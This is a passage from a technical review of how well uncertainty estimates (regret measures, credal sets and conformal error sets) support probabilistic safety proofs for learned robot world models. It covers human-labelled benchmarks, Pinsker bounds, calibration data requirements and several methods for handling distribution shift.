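Computing regret requires the true distribution $p$, but most datasets have only one label per input. Paplhám and colleagues used image collections in which many people labelled each picture, and took the distribution of votes as $p$. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The DCIC collection contains eight real datasets with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from photographs. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods (fifteen on DCIC) by normalised regret-coverage area and by the usual tests, using each method's epistemic estimate as the score. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. Regret is measured under log loss, except on APPA-REAL, which uses absolute error.

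| Compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret ranking from another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| OOD detection, near sets | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, far sets | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Selective prediction is a retention test based on total risk. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between seeds.

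The weak agreement with OOD detection on CIFAR-10H fits the earlier argument that the best OOD detector ignores the model's error. But with only fourteen methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.53 to be distinguishable from zero. The figures for CIFAR-10H and DCIC rule out close agreement, but a moderate relation could exist, as it seems to on APPA-REAL.

Three methods on CIFAR-10H show how far the rankings diverge. An *evidential network* is a single network trained to output a distribution over class probabilities. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, then samples several networks from that distribution. Ranks among the fourteen methods are in brackets.

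| Method | AUROC, near OOD sets | Normalised regret area | Raw regret area (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.902 (1st) | 0.478 (8th) | 0.136 (3rd) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11th) | 0.246 (2nd) | 0.112 (1st) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5th) | 0.153 (1st) | 0.814 (14th) |

The evidential network ranks its regret best and has the largest raw area. Normalising removes the size of the regret to isolate the ranking, so the normalised area, like a rank correlation, doesn't measure how large the regret is.

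The regret rankings also depend on the choice of loss. The evidential network ranks first under log loss but thirteenth under the Brier score, and the pairwise correlations between the rankings under log loss, Brier score and error rate are only 0.25 to 0.44.

Active learning results conflict with regret for a different reason. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which DCIC images to label next, but choosing by a standard score from the same network worked better in 79 of 81 comparisons. Labeling an image is valuable if retraining on it improves predictions on other images, and an image with high regret may be too unusual to do that.

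Selective prediction agrees closely with regret on CIFAR-10H because most of the risk there is regret, 69% for the typical method. Ordering the images by true risk or by true regret gives almost the same result, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the researchers trained the DCIC networks on the full distribution of votes, regret fell from 59% to 37% of the risk, and the two orders agreed less. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree datasets, the selective prediction and regret rankings of methods correlated at only 0.25, although the regret rankings from two seeds still correlated at 0.82. A retention curve is a fair substitute for regret while a model is mediocre, but a poor one as the model improves and noise makes up most of its remaining risk. This may well be true of a model good enough for a safety proof.

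### Limits of human labels

Paplhám and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested one network architecture per dataset, with three random seeds, or five on APPA-REAL. The regret they measured includes any shortfall from the best predictor, whether from limited data or from other causes such as an unsuitable architecture or incomplete training. They also measured it against votes, which only approximate the true distribution.

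Fifty votes also limit the precision of the measured log-loss regret. If two labels are plausible, sampling error in the votes adds about $1/(2 \times 50) = 0.01$ nats, so even a perfect classifier would appear to have some regret. This is small next to the average of 0.34 nats measured for a dropout network with 95% accuracy, but it would hide the regret of a much better model.

The study also did not measure regret under dataset shift. It measured regret on images from the same collections as the training images and used the OOD images only for the detection test. Blurring the CIFAR-10H images would not be enough to do this, because people would disagree more about the blurred images and someone would have to collect new votes. The study shows which methods find regret on familiar data, but their ranking might change under shift.

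### What ensemble disagreement leaves out

Regret has two sources, *variance* and *bias*. Variance is how much predictions change with the training sample and the random start, and bias is any error in the same direction that all these predictions share. Jiménez and colleagues made both visible in the simulations described earlier by training repeatedly on fresh samples from a known process.

With 100 training points per sample, the true variance from both causes together averaged 0.041, while the estimate was 0.007 from a deep ensemble and 0.009 from Monte Carlo dropout. With 500 points, the true variance was 0.013 and the ensemble's estimate was 0.004. Two approximations to the Bayesian posterior greatly overestimated the variance, giving 4.2 and 2.1 at 100 points. None of the estimates included the bias, which was often larger than the estimate and largely uncorrelated with it. With more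 data, the estimated uncertainty fell even in the region where the predictions remained wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues also tried this on New York taxi trips. They split 1.2 million training records into 100 parts and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predicted log duration was about 0.0129, of which about 0.0096 came from random starts. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave a variance estimate of 0.0083. Splitting a very large dataset gives a rough measure of variance without a simulator, but it can't reveal a bias that all the networks share.

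A short identity makes the problem with ensembles precise. Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the members' predictions, $\bar f$ their average and $\mu_p$ the true mean. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \mu_p)^2 = (\bar f - \mu_p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The left side is the members' average regret, and the last term is their disagreement. Disagreement therefore equals the amount by which averaging the predictions reduces the regret. If five networks predict stopping distances of 338, 339, 340, 341 and 342 millimetres and the true mean is 360, the disagreement is 2 square millimetres, while the regret of the averaged prediction is 400.

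The Bayesian result that variance equals expected regret assumes that the truth is distributed like a draw from the posterior. This assumption fails when five networks share a mistake, because the truth then lies outside the range of their predictions.

### Can current methods separate the two uncertainties?

One might expect epistemic and aleatoric estimates to differ if the first measured only regret and the second only noise. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of these produce a spread of forecasts that the entropy formula can split into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two uncertainties.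 They considered some correlation unavoidable, since ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and the model has less data on them, but they put it at 0.45 or less.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true noise and the true regret can themselves be strongly correlated, for example if a classifier errs mostly on ambiguous pictures. The rank correlation between them was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, so a correlation of 0.93 between the estimates is weak evidence of failure. The reply is less convincing for other datasets. The correlation between true noise and true regret was at most 0.62 on the DCIC datasets when the networks learned from the full votes, and the difference between 0.45 and 0.78 on ImageNet is still unexplained.

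The theorem about weighted sums provides a better test. If a method estimates noise and regret separately, some weighted sum of its two estimates should select inputs better than either estimate alone or their unweighted sum. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method was from the best possible trade-off between coverage, risk and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On Pig and Treeversity#6, two DCIC datasets where true risk and regret order the images differently, the typical method's best weighted sum scored 0.40 and 0.28. That was only 4% and 9% better than its best single score, even though the researchers chose the weights on the test data. So the reply undermines the argument from correlations, but its results still support the conclusion that current methods barely separate noise from regret.

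The aleatoric estimate can be a better guide to regret than the epistemic estimate. Under log loss on CIFAR-10H, it gave a smaller regret area for 13 of the 14 methods, mostly by a small margin. This would be expected if the methods' noise estimates include their own bias, as in the simulations, though the correlation between the true aleatoric and epistemic parts would also contribute.

### Sets of forecasts

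Some methods report a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single number. The set may consist of all weighted averages of an ensemble's forecasts. This form suits a verifier because the verifier could check every model in the set. If the set contains the true distribution, the total variation distance between the truth and any forecast in the set is at most the largest gap, over all events, between the highest and lowest probabilities the set allows for an event.

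It is hard to check whether the set contains the true probabilities when each input has only one outcome. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, test a necessary condition, which is that some weighted average of the set's members is calibrated. The weights can vary by input. If no such average exists, the set misses the true probabilities for at least some inputs. Finding one is only weak evidence that the set contains them, because a calibrated forecast can still be far from the true probabilities on individual inputs, which is the error that the grouping loss measures.

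Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built credal sets and ordinary ensemble estimates from the same forecasts. Neither representation was better under every method of converting it to an uncertainty score. They tested only selective prediction and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which don't show how often the credal sets contained the true distribution.

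### From regret to the harm probability

Log-loss regret has a direct connection to the harm inequality, which needs the total variation distance between the true dynamics $P$ and the model $\hat P$. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds that distance by the KL divergence in nats:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat P) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, \hat P)}$$

The one-step budget was a distance of 1 in 10 million. To guarantee it this way, the regret must be at most $2 \times (10^{-7})^2 = 2 \times 10^{-14}$ nats. The dropout network's regret of 0.34 nats guarantees only that the average distance is below about 0.41.

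A proof can do much better by applying the argument to the whole run. KL divergences add up along a trajectory. The divergence between the true and the modelled distribution of entire runs is the sum of the expected one-step regrets over the states that the policy reaches under the true dynamics. Sorting all runs into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase it. With $p$ for the true harm probability and $\hat p$ for the modelled one, this gives

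$$p \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k) \,\Vert\, \hat P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k)\big)\Big]$$

In the running example, the modelled rate is 1 in 10,000 and the specification allows 2 in 10,000, so the left side is $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$. If the regret summed over 1,000 steps is smaller than that, the true rate must be below 2 in 10,000.

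| Method of proof | Largest average regret per step (nats) |
|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality at each step | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Pinsker's inequality once, for the whole run | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Direct comparison of harm probabilities | $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The last requirement is about two million times looser than the first. Pinsker's inequality has to hold even in the worst case, an event with a probability near 50%, where a small error barely changes the log loss. Harm is rare here, and getting a rare event's probability wrong by a factor of two increases the log loss relatively more.

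The looser requirement is still strict. If stopping points are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the predicted mean can be off by at most 0.28 micrometres, compared with 0.25 nanometres under the one-step distance budget. A model that gives zero probability to a possible event, like the missing floor hatch, has infinite log-loss regret, however rare the event is.

Squared-error regret avoids these extremes for nearly deterministic machines. Its square root is the distance in metres between the predicted and true means, the kind of error the Lipschitz bound uses. But the bound requires the largest error at any state along the way, which an average regret doesn't provide.

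### Simulators and ordinary data

Each situation usually occurs only once in an ordinary dataset, and one outcome can't show whether the model was wrong, as with the robot's unexpectedly long slide. A million records from other situations can't show this either without an assumption about how similar the situations are.

Ordinary data can still bound the average regret from both sides. For the losses in the table above (with discrete outcomes for log loss), the aleatoric part is never negative, so the average regret is at most the average loss, apart from sampling error. This upper bound is useful only if there is little noise. If another model has a lower average loss on the same data, the difference is a lower bound on the first model's average regret, because the noise cancels. The estimators of grouping loss also give lower bounds.

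In a simulator, engineers can return to the same state, repeat the same action and count the outcomes. With two common outcomes, $n$ repetitions add about $1/(2n)$ nats of sampling error, so reducing this error to $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ nats takes about 13 million repetitions for every pair of state and action. If the transition probabilities are in the simulator's code, engineers can compute the regret exactly instead. They can also measure how the regret changes when they make the simulated floor slippery or let an optimised policy choose the states. Votes on photographs don't allow such tests.

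The result is the regret relative to the simulator. The engineers can't simply add the simulator's own error to it, because KL divergences, unlike total variation distances, don't obey a triangle inequality. They would first have to convert the regret into a total variation distance and then add the distance between the simulator and the warehouse, which they can't read from any code.

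## Coverage of error sets under shift

Regret estimates are averages, but a verifier needs a set meant to contain the model's error at each step, and the probability that the error falls outside it. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets from errors on held-out data. *Coverage* is how often the true outcome falls inside them.

### Split conformal prediction for a world model

The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, uses one part of the recorded data for training and another for calibration. For a world model $\hat f$ that predicts the next state from a state $s$ and an action $a$, it has four steps:

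1. Set aside $n$ transitions $(s_i, a_i, s_i')$ that play no part in training.
2. For each transition, compute the residual $e_i = s_i' - \hat f(s_i, a_i)$ and its length $r_i = \|e_i\|$.
3. Choose a failure probability $\delta$, sort the lengths, and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
4. Around each new prediction, draw a ball of radius $q$. This ball is the error set.

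Suppose nine calibration errors are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.5 millimetres. For $\delta = 0.2$, $k$ is 8 and the radius is 3.0 millimetres. If the next error comes from the same source as these nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking. It exceeds 3.0 millimetres only if it takes one of the two highest places, which has a probability of 20%. For $\delta = 0.1$, the radius is the largest error, 4.5 millimetres. For $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the radius is infinite.

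The same argument gives the general guarantee:

$$P\big(\|s' - \hat f(s,a)\| \le q\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of errors, because a worse model gets a larger radius. It assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and deployment data would not change their joint distribution. Dataset shift usually violates this assumption.

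The residuals include randomness in the outcome, so the error set covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This suits a verifier whose world model predicts a single next state, with the set accounting for all variation around that prediction.

### What a coverage figure can hide

The guarantee applies to *marginal coverage*, the share of all predictions whose error falls inside the set. Suppose 90% of the robot's steps are in the main aisle and 10% are on the loading ramp. A set with the same radius in both places might contain 99% of the errors in the aisle but only 9% of those on the ramp, and marginal coverage would still be 90%.

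*Conditional coverage* is the coverage at one state and action. A verifier would like it to be high everywhere but can't measure it directly, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. A practical substitute is *worst-group coverage*, for which the tester divides the inputs into groups, such as aisle and ramp, and reports the lowest coverage in any group, 9% in this example. This measure can't reveal a problem that affects only part of a group.

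*Whole-trajectory coverage* is the share of runs in which every error stays inside its set. Per-step coverage is a poor guide to it. With 99.9% coverage at each of 1,000 steps, whole-trajectory coverage is 37% if misses are independent. It rises to 99.9% if all the misses fall in the same 0.1% of runs, and drops to zero if every run has exactly one miss.

Testers should also report *set size* alongside coverage, since an infinite set always covers the outcome. Volume is a common measure, but how far the set extends towards an obstacle matters more for a proof. Coverage counts a miss by 1 millimetre the same as a miss by 50 metres, so testers should report the *overshoot*, which is how far the true outcome falls outside the set. For one-dimensional predictions, the *interval score* combines size and overshoot by adding the width of the interval to $2/\delta$ times the overshoot. At a failure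 probability $\delta$ of 1 in 10 million, missing by 1 millimetre raises the score as much as making the interval 20 kilometres wider.

### SLS2: from error sets to a safe plan

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal sets to plan a robot's movements from camera images. In their method, SLS2, a neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers (5 or 12 numbers in the safety experiments). This list and its latest change form the state, and a second network predicts the next state.

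A ball is a poor shape for the error set if the model is accurate in some directions and not in others. SLS2 therefore estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,a)$ for the errors and scores each calibration error by

$$r_i = e_i^\top\, \Sigma(s_i, a_i)^{-1} e_i$$

The error set contains every error whose score is at most $q$, which makes it an ellipsoid. If the typical error is 1 millimetre sideways and 10 millimetres along the direction of travel, then $q = 9$ gives an ellipse that extends 3 millimetres sideways and 30 along. The covariance matrix need not be accurate, because calibration corrects the overall size, but a bad matrix still produces sets that are too large in some places and too small in others. For two of the three safety tasks, Nath and colleagues used one fixed matrix, so the set had the same size and shape everywhere.

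SLS2 calibrates each step of the $T$-step planning horizon at a miss probability of $\delta/T$. By the union bound, the probability of any miss over the horizon is then at most $\delta$, whether or not the misses are independent.

*System level synthesis*, the control method in the name, chooses the planned path and a feedback controller together. For each earlier step $j$ and later step $k$, it computes a matrix $\Phi_{k,j}$ that describes how far an error at step $j$ still displaces the state at step $k$ after the controller's corrections. Adding these displacements to the planned state $\zeta_k$ gives a *tube* of states that the errors can produce:

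$$\mathcal{R}_k = \zeta_k \oplus \bigoplus_{j=0}^{k-1} \Phi_{k,j}\,\mathcal{B}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a ball of radius 1, and $\oplus$ adds every point of one set to every point of another. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube satisfies the safety constraint. Feedback shrinks old errors, so the tube can grow more slowly than the Lipschitz bound would allow without feedback.

Because the states are compressed pictures, nobody can write a constraint such as "the gripper stays below 9 centimetres" directly in terms of them. Nath and colleagues instead train a classifier to recognise states that violate the constraint, and use conformal prediction again to set a cautious threshold for it. Their theorem bounds the probability that the state leaves its tube, but a full safety proof would also have to add the probability that the classifier misses a violation. The theorem also relies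 on a linear approximation of the model around the planned path.

To keep the planner close to its data, SLS2 requires the tube to stay inside an *in-domain region*, an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. This constraint doesn't establish exchangeability, which the theorem assumes separately. The calibration data came from expert rollouts, whereas the planner chooses its own actions, so the shift is policy-induced. The paper describes the calibration data as held out, but its appendix says they come from the same expert rollouts used to train the models. If the models were trained on the calibration transitions themselves, their errors on those transitions would be smaller than on new ones, and the error sets would be too small.

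Nath and colleagues tested SLS2 in simulation from 35 random starting points per task. The table gives the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | SLS2 | Same planner without tubes | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm that must avoid certain angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arm that must carry a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms that must lift a rope over a bump | 100% | 69% | 54% |

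The tubes accounted for most of the gain with the cube and the rope. They also made the planner more cautious, and it got the rope to its goal in 89% of runs, compared with 100% without constraints. Without the tubes, the in-domain region had no consistent effect, raising safety from 25% to 31% with the cube but lowering it from 78% to 69% with the rope.

These are good results for planning from pictures, but 35 safe runs out of 35 show only that the violation rate is below about 8%, with 95% confidence. The permitted failure probabilities were also large, at 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope. A high safety rate doesn't establish high coverage, because a robot can leave its tube without hitting anything.

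### How much calibration data a guarantee needs

The rule for $k$ determines the smallest usable calibration set. With a failure probability of $\delta/T$ per step, the radius is finite only if $k \le n$, so

$$(n+1)\Big(1 - \frac{\delta}{T}\Big) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{T}{\delta} - 1$$

For a 5% failure probability over 20 steps, this gives 399 transitions. For the running budget of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, it gives 9,999,999. The largest calibration set in the SLS2 experiments had 100,000 transitions, after half of the data was used to estimate the covariance. That is enough for a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per step, a hundred times the per-step budget of 1 in 10 million.

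Even the minimum leaves a lot to luck. At that size, the radius is the largest error in the calibration set, so one faulty sensor reading can make it uselessly wide. A calibration set may also happen to contain no large errors. The conformal guarantee averages over such accidents, and for a particular calibration set of minimum size, the true failure rate exceeds the target with a probability of about 37%. Reducing this risk to 5% takes about three times as much data, if the calibration examples are independent:

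| Guarantee | Minimum for a finite radius | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over 20 steps, calibrated per step | 399 transitions | 1,197 transitions |
| 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, calibrated per step | 10 million transitions | 30 million transitions |
| 1 in 10,000 per run, calibrated on whole runs | 9,999 runs | 30,000 runs |

Calibrating on whole runs avoids having to treat neighbouring transitions of the same run as independent, but it doesn't reduce the amount of driving, because 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps contain 10 million transitions. As with the floor hatch, 30,000 safe runs would be enough without a world model, so conformal prediction is worthwhile only if several proofs about one policy, such as one about collisions and one about speed near people, use the same error sets.

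### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, calibrate predictions over many steps. They start the world model and the real system in the same state, run both under the same policy, and compare the two states after each step. The measured error includes any growth along the rollout, so the proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. For each starting state, a verifier checks whether any resulting set contains an unsafe state.

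To cover the whole trajectory, one can divide $\delta$ among the steps, as SLS2 does, or give each run a single score:

$$r = \max_{t}\; w_t\, \|s_t - \hat s_t\|$$

The weights $w_t$ prevent late steps, where errors are usually largest, from determining the radius at every step. Ma and colleagues used 100 of their 1,000 calibration runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to find the radius. They expected this score to give tighter sets than dividing $\delta$, but in most tasks the two methods gave nearly the same result, and in one drone task dividing $\delta$ worked better. In their trained systems, the error bounds changed little over time, so weighting the steps could help only a little.

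They also trained the policy and the world model to make verification easier. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the resulting policy had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps. Policies from five other training methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of the other methods obtained long guarantees in the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place. A safety guarantee therefore has to be read alongside a measure of task performance, for the same reason that coverage has to be read alongside set size.

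The guarantee itself is modest. Ma and colleagues tested 2,000 further starting states. If a share $v$ of them passes the check, the probability of a safe run is at least

$$\Big(v - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2 \cdot 2000}\ln\tfrac{2}{0.05}}\Big)(1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.05)$$

Even if every starting state passes, this comes to 83%, whereas the running example requires 99.98%.

The proof assumes conditional coverage, meaning that the sets cover at least 90% of runs from every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. The proof is easy to repair, because a run can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the run leaves its sets. The probability of safety is therefore at least the share of starting states that pass minus 0.1. When nearly all starting states pass, this bound is almost the same as the one under conditional coverage.

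### Three repairs for shift

All of this assumes that the calibration data still represent the conditions of use. If engineers calibrate the robot's stopping error on dry concrete and get a radius of 3 millimetres, the radius will fail at almost every stop on the soapy floor, where the robot slides 1.7 metres further than predicted. Researchers have proposed three main ways to restore coverage under shift:

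| Method | Change to the sets | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Calibration errors count for more if they come from inputs that are common in use | A known ratio between the two input densities, and no concept shift | Marginal coverage on the new inputs |
| Robust conformal prediction | A higher quantile or an added margin | A stated limit on the size of the shift | Marginal coverage for any shift within the limit |
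| Adaptive conformal inference | Wider sets after a miss, narrower sets after a hit | Each outcome becomes known before the next prediction | A long-run average miss rate |

#### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proposed the weighted version in 2019. Each calibration error gets the weight $p_{\text{use}}(x)/p_{\text{cal}}(x)$, so an error on the ramp counts five times as much if ramps are five times as common in use as in calibration. The method weights the new input by the same rule and treats its unknown error as infinite. The radius is the smallest value for which the errors up to that size carry at least $1-\delta$ of the total weight.

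Unfamiliar inputs therefore require much more calibration data. At a state that is $\kappa$ times as common in use as in calibration, a finite radius requires about $\kappa$ times the usual minimum. For $\kappa = 1000$ and a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, that is 10 billion transitions. If the calibration data contain nothing from such states, the ratio is infinite and so is the radius. An infinite radius is correct here, but it doesn't help a planner that has to pass through those states.

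Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, want a robot to cross such areas briefly and safely. They don't know the density ratio, so they weight each calibration error by its closeness to the planned state and action. This loses the exact guarantee. To bound the loss, they assume that the distribution of errors changes gradually, by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation distance per unit of distance. If calibration point $i$ lies at distance $d_i$ and has a share $\tilde w_i$ of the weight, then

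$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + 2\epsilon \sum_i \tilde w_i d_i$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and all calibration points at distance 1, the second term can reach 2 percentage points, or 200,000 times the per-step budget. Giving more weight to close points reduces this term, but then fewer errors determine the quantile, and eventually the radius becomes infinite. The bound must also allow for the width of the tube, since the robot won't follow the planned path exactly.

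Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, with plans 15 steps long and a failure probability of 10% per plan. Inside the training region, the ellipsoids contained more than 99.33% of the errors, as intended. They then trained the model only on data from two outer strips of the plane and changed the dynamics in the gap between them, so that the car tended to steer towards an obstacle there. The whole test route lay in this gap. During the first steps, the errors fell outside the ellipsoids, and the assumption of gradual change did not help. Later errors fell inside only as the program added recent errors to the calibration set. This took longer with 4,250 initial calibration points than with 2,250, because the old errors outweighed the new ones.

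The error sets still improved safety. In a second test with a similar gap, over 10 runs, the planner failed twice without error sets, once with spherical sets, and never with ellipsoids. The model's average prediction error was almost the same in all three cases, but the closest approach to the obstacle averaged 1.46 metres with ellipsoids and 1.32 metres without error sets. With a simulated quadcopter, the ellipsoids raised the number of successful runs from 4 to 8 out of 10.

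Replanning weakens the guarantee further. In these experiments, the first step of each new plan has a failure probability of 0.67%. These probabilities sum to 100% after 150 steps, so the bound then guarantees nothing, even without the terms for shift.

#### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction can be used without knowing which inputs have become more common. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply it to whole trajectories. They assume that the distributions of trajectories in the simulator and in use differ by at most $\epsilon$. The two distributions of any score computed from a trajectory then also differ by at most $\epsilon$.

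A shift of size $\epsilon$ in total variation distance can raise the failure probability by at most $\epsilon$, so one can correct for it by calibrating at $\delta - \epsilon$ instead of $\delta$. This requires at least $1/(\delta - \epsilon) - 1$ trajectories, and the radius is infinite if $\epsilon \geq \delta$.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model predicts the height of a simulated F-16 aircraft. The random noise in the height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use, which they treat as a shift of up to 0.142. For a failure probability of 20%, the corrected method calibrates at 5.8%. It reached the intended 80% coverage, while the uncorrected method fell short. They also tested two scores that are more conservative and indicate which part of a specification might fail. The uncorrected method reached 80% with these scores too. A method can therefore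 exceed its target coverage because another part of it is conservative, even if it has no protection against shift.

The running budget leaves almost no room for a shift of this kind. With $\delta$ at 1 in 10,000 per run, $\epsilon$ has to be even smaller. If soap is on the floor in 1 of 10,000 runs and never was during calibration, that shift alone uses up the whole budget.

A limit in metres can be more practical. If the shift increases each error by at most $r$ metres, adding $r$ to the radius preserves the original failure probability, however often the shift occurs. If the friction coefficient can fall as low as 0.1, $r$ is 1.7 metres for the robot at 2 metres per second, which would rule out most aisles. At 0.5 metres per second, $r$ falls to 11 centimetres. The verifier could therefore accept a plan in which the robot slows down wherever there might be soap.

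In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a limit of this type for a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two moving obstacles. To keep the margin small, they first train a generative model to produce prediction errors suited to the current conditions, summarised by the obstacles' sideways speed. The margin then only has to cover the difference between generated and real errors. They tested ten environments with increasingly different obstacle paths, including five environments the generative model had not seen. With the margin, the method kept its 90% coverage target and near-perfect safety in all ten. Without it, the generated errors alone did not prevent collisions when the vehicle followed a fixed plan.

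When the vehicle replanned at each step, collisions became rarer even where coverage was poor, so a vehicle can have a good safety record even when its error sets are invalid. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few trajectories recorded under the new conditions or similar ones.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the robust method to policy-induced shift. A car's planner predicts how pedestrians will move, but pedestrians react to the car, so a new driving policy leads to situations that are rare in the data. The researchers divide the possible situations into regions and calibrate each separately. Within a region, they assume the distribution of errors changes by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance, so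 a change of policy can shift it by at most $L_R$ times the region's diameter. Calibrating for a shift of that size guarantees coverage in every region, a form of worst-group coverage. In simulation, the car succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs with several pedestrians.

The shift within a region must be smaller than the permitted failure probability. If $L_R$ is 0.01 per metre, a failure probability of 1 in 10 million requires regions less than 10 micrometres across, and each region needs more than 10 million calibration examples of its own. This method therefore cannot achieve worst-group coverage at the level of the running budget in practice.

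#### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive method in 2021 that makes no assumption about the shift. It changes the failure probability used for calibration after each step $t$. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the outcome missed its set and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - m_t)$$

For a target of $\delta = 0.02$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0049, which widens the next set. Each hit raises it by 0.0001, so 49 hits cancel one miss. Once $\delta_t$ falls below zero the set is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and must miss. This keeps $\delta_t$ within narrow limits, and adding up the updates over $N$ steps gives

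$$\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t - \delta\Big| \le \frac{1 + \gamma}{\gamma N}$$

The average miss rate approaches the target under any shift, including concept shift, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. But with this step size, the average is only guaranteed to be within 20 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 in 10 million takes two billion steps.

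An average also doesn't show when the misses occur. A method that reported infinite sets 98% of the time and empty ones otherwise would meet a 2% target exactly. More realistically, the misses will cluster just after a change, such as during the robot's first metres on soap. Wang and colleagues object to adaptive methods because the sets respond only to errors that have already happened. Kwon and colleagues' safety filter relies on a guarantee about the long-run average. Such a guarantee is useful for a system that can survive a miss and learn from it, but if the first miss is a collision, the set widens too late to prevent it.

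### Two worlds with the same data

No method can avoid assumptions about shift altogether. Suppose engineers have collected data only in the main aisle, and the floor behind a closed door is also dry concrete in world A but ice in world B. The two worlds agree wherever the engineers collected data, so any dataset they could have gathered is equally likely in both. Every metric, including ECE, AUROC, retention curves, and estimates of regret and coverage, is calculated from the data and the model's outputs. Each metric therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, although the model's error behind the door may be 1 millimetre in one and several metres in the other.

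The same applies to any error bound. Let $U$ be the bound that some method calculates from the data for a state behind the door, and suppose it must hold with probability $1-\delta$ in every possible world. For any number $b$, there is a world in which the error behind the door is $b$ and everything in the aisle is unchanged. So

$$P(U \ge b) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } b$$

The distribution of $U$ is the same in all these worlds, so this is possible only if $U$ is infinite with probability at least $1-\delta$. A method that usually returns a finite bound there must exclude some worlds by assumption. More data from the aisle doesn't change this. The same argument applies to shifts over time, such as when the data was collected yesterday and the soap was spilled today.

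Smoothness is the most common assumption. If the model's error is at most 1 millimetre at a tested state and can change by at most 5 millimetres per metre, it is at most 3.5 millimetres half a metre away. Two nearby states with very different errors are enough to refute a limit on the rate of change, but data can't confirm one, because the error may change faster between the tested states or beyond them. The steepest change in the data is therefore only a lower bound on the true limit.

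Staying within the data, as SLS2 does with its in-domain region, also assumes that the region has no gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues' car had training data only from two outer strips, so an ellipsoid fitted to the car's position would include the strip between them, and the middle of that gap would even count as the most typical place. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by training their network so that its states roughly follow a normal distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that there are no gaps.

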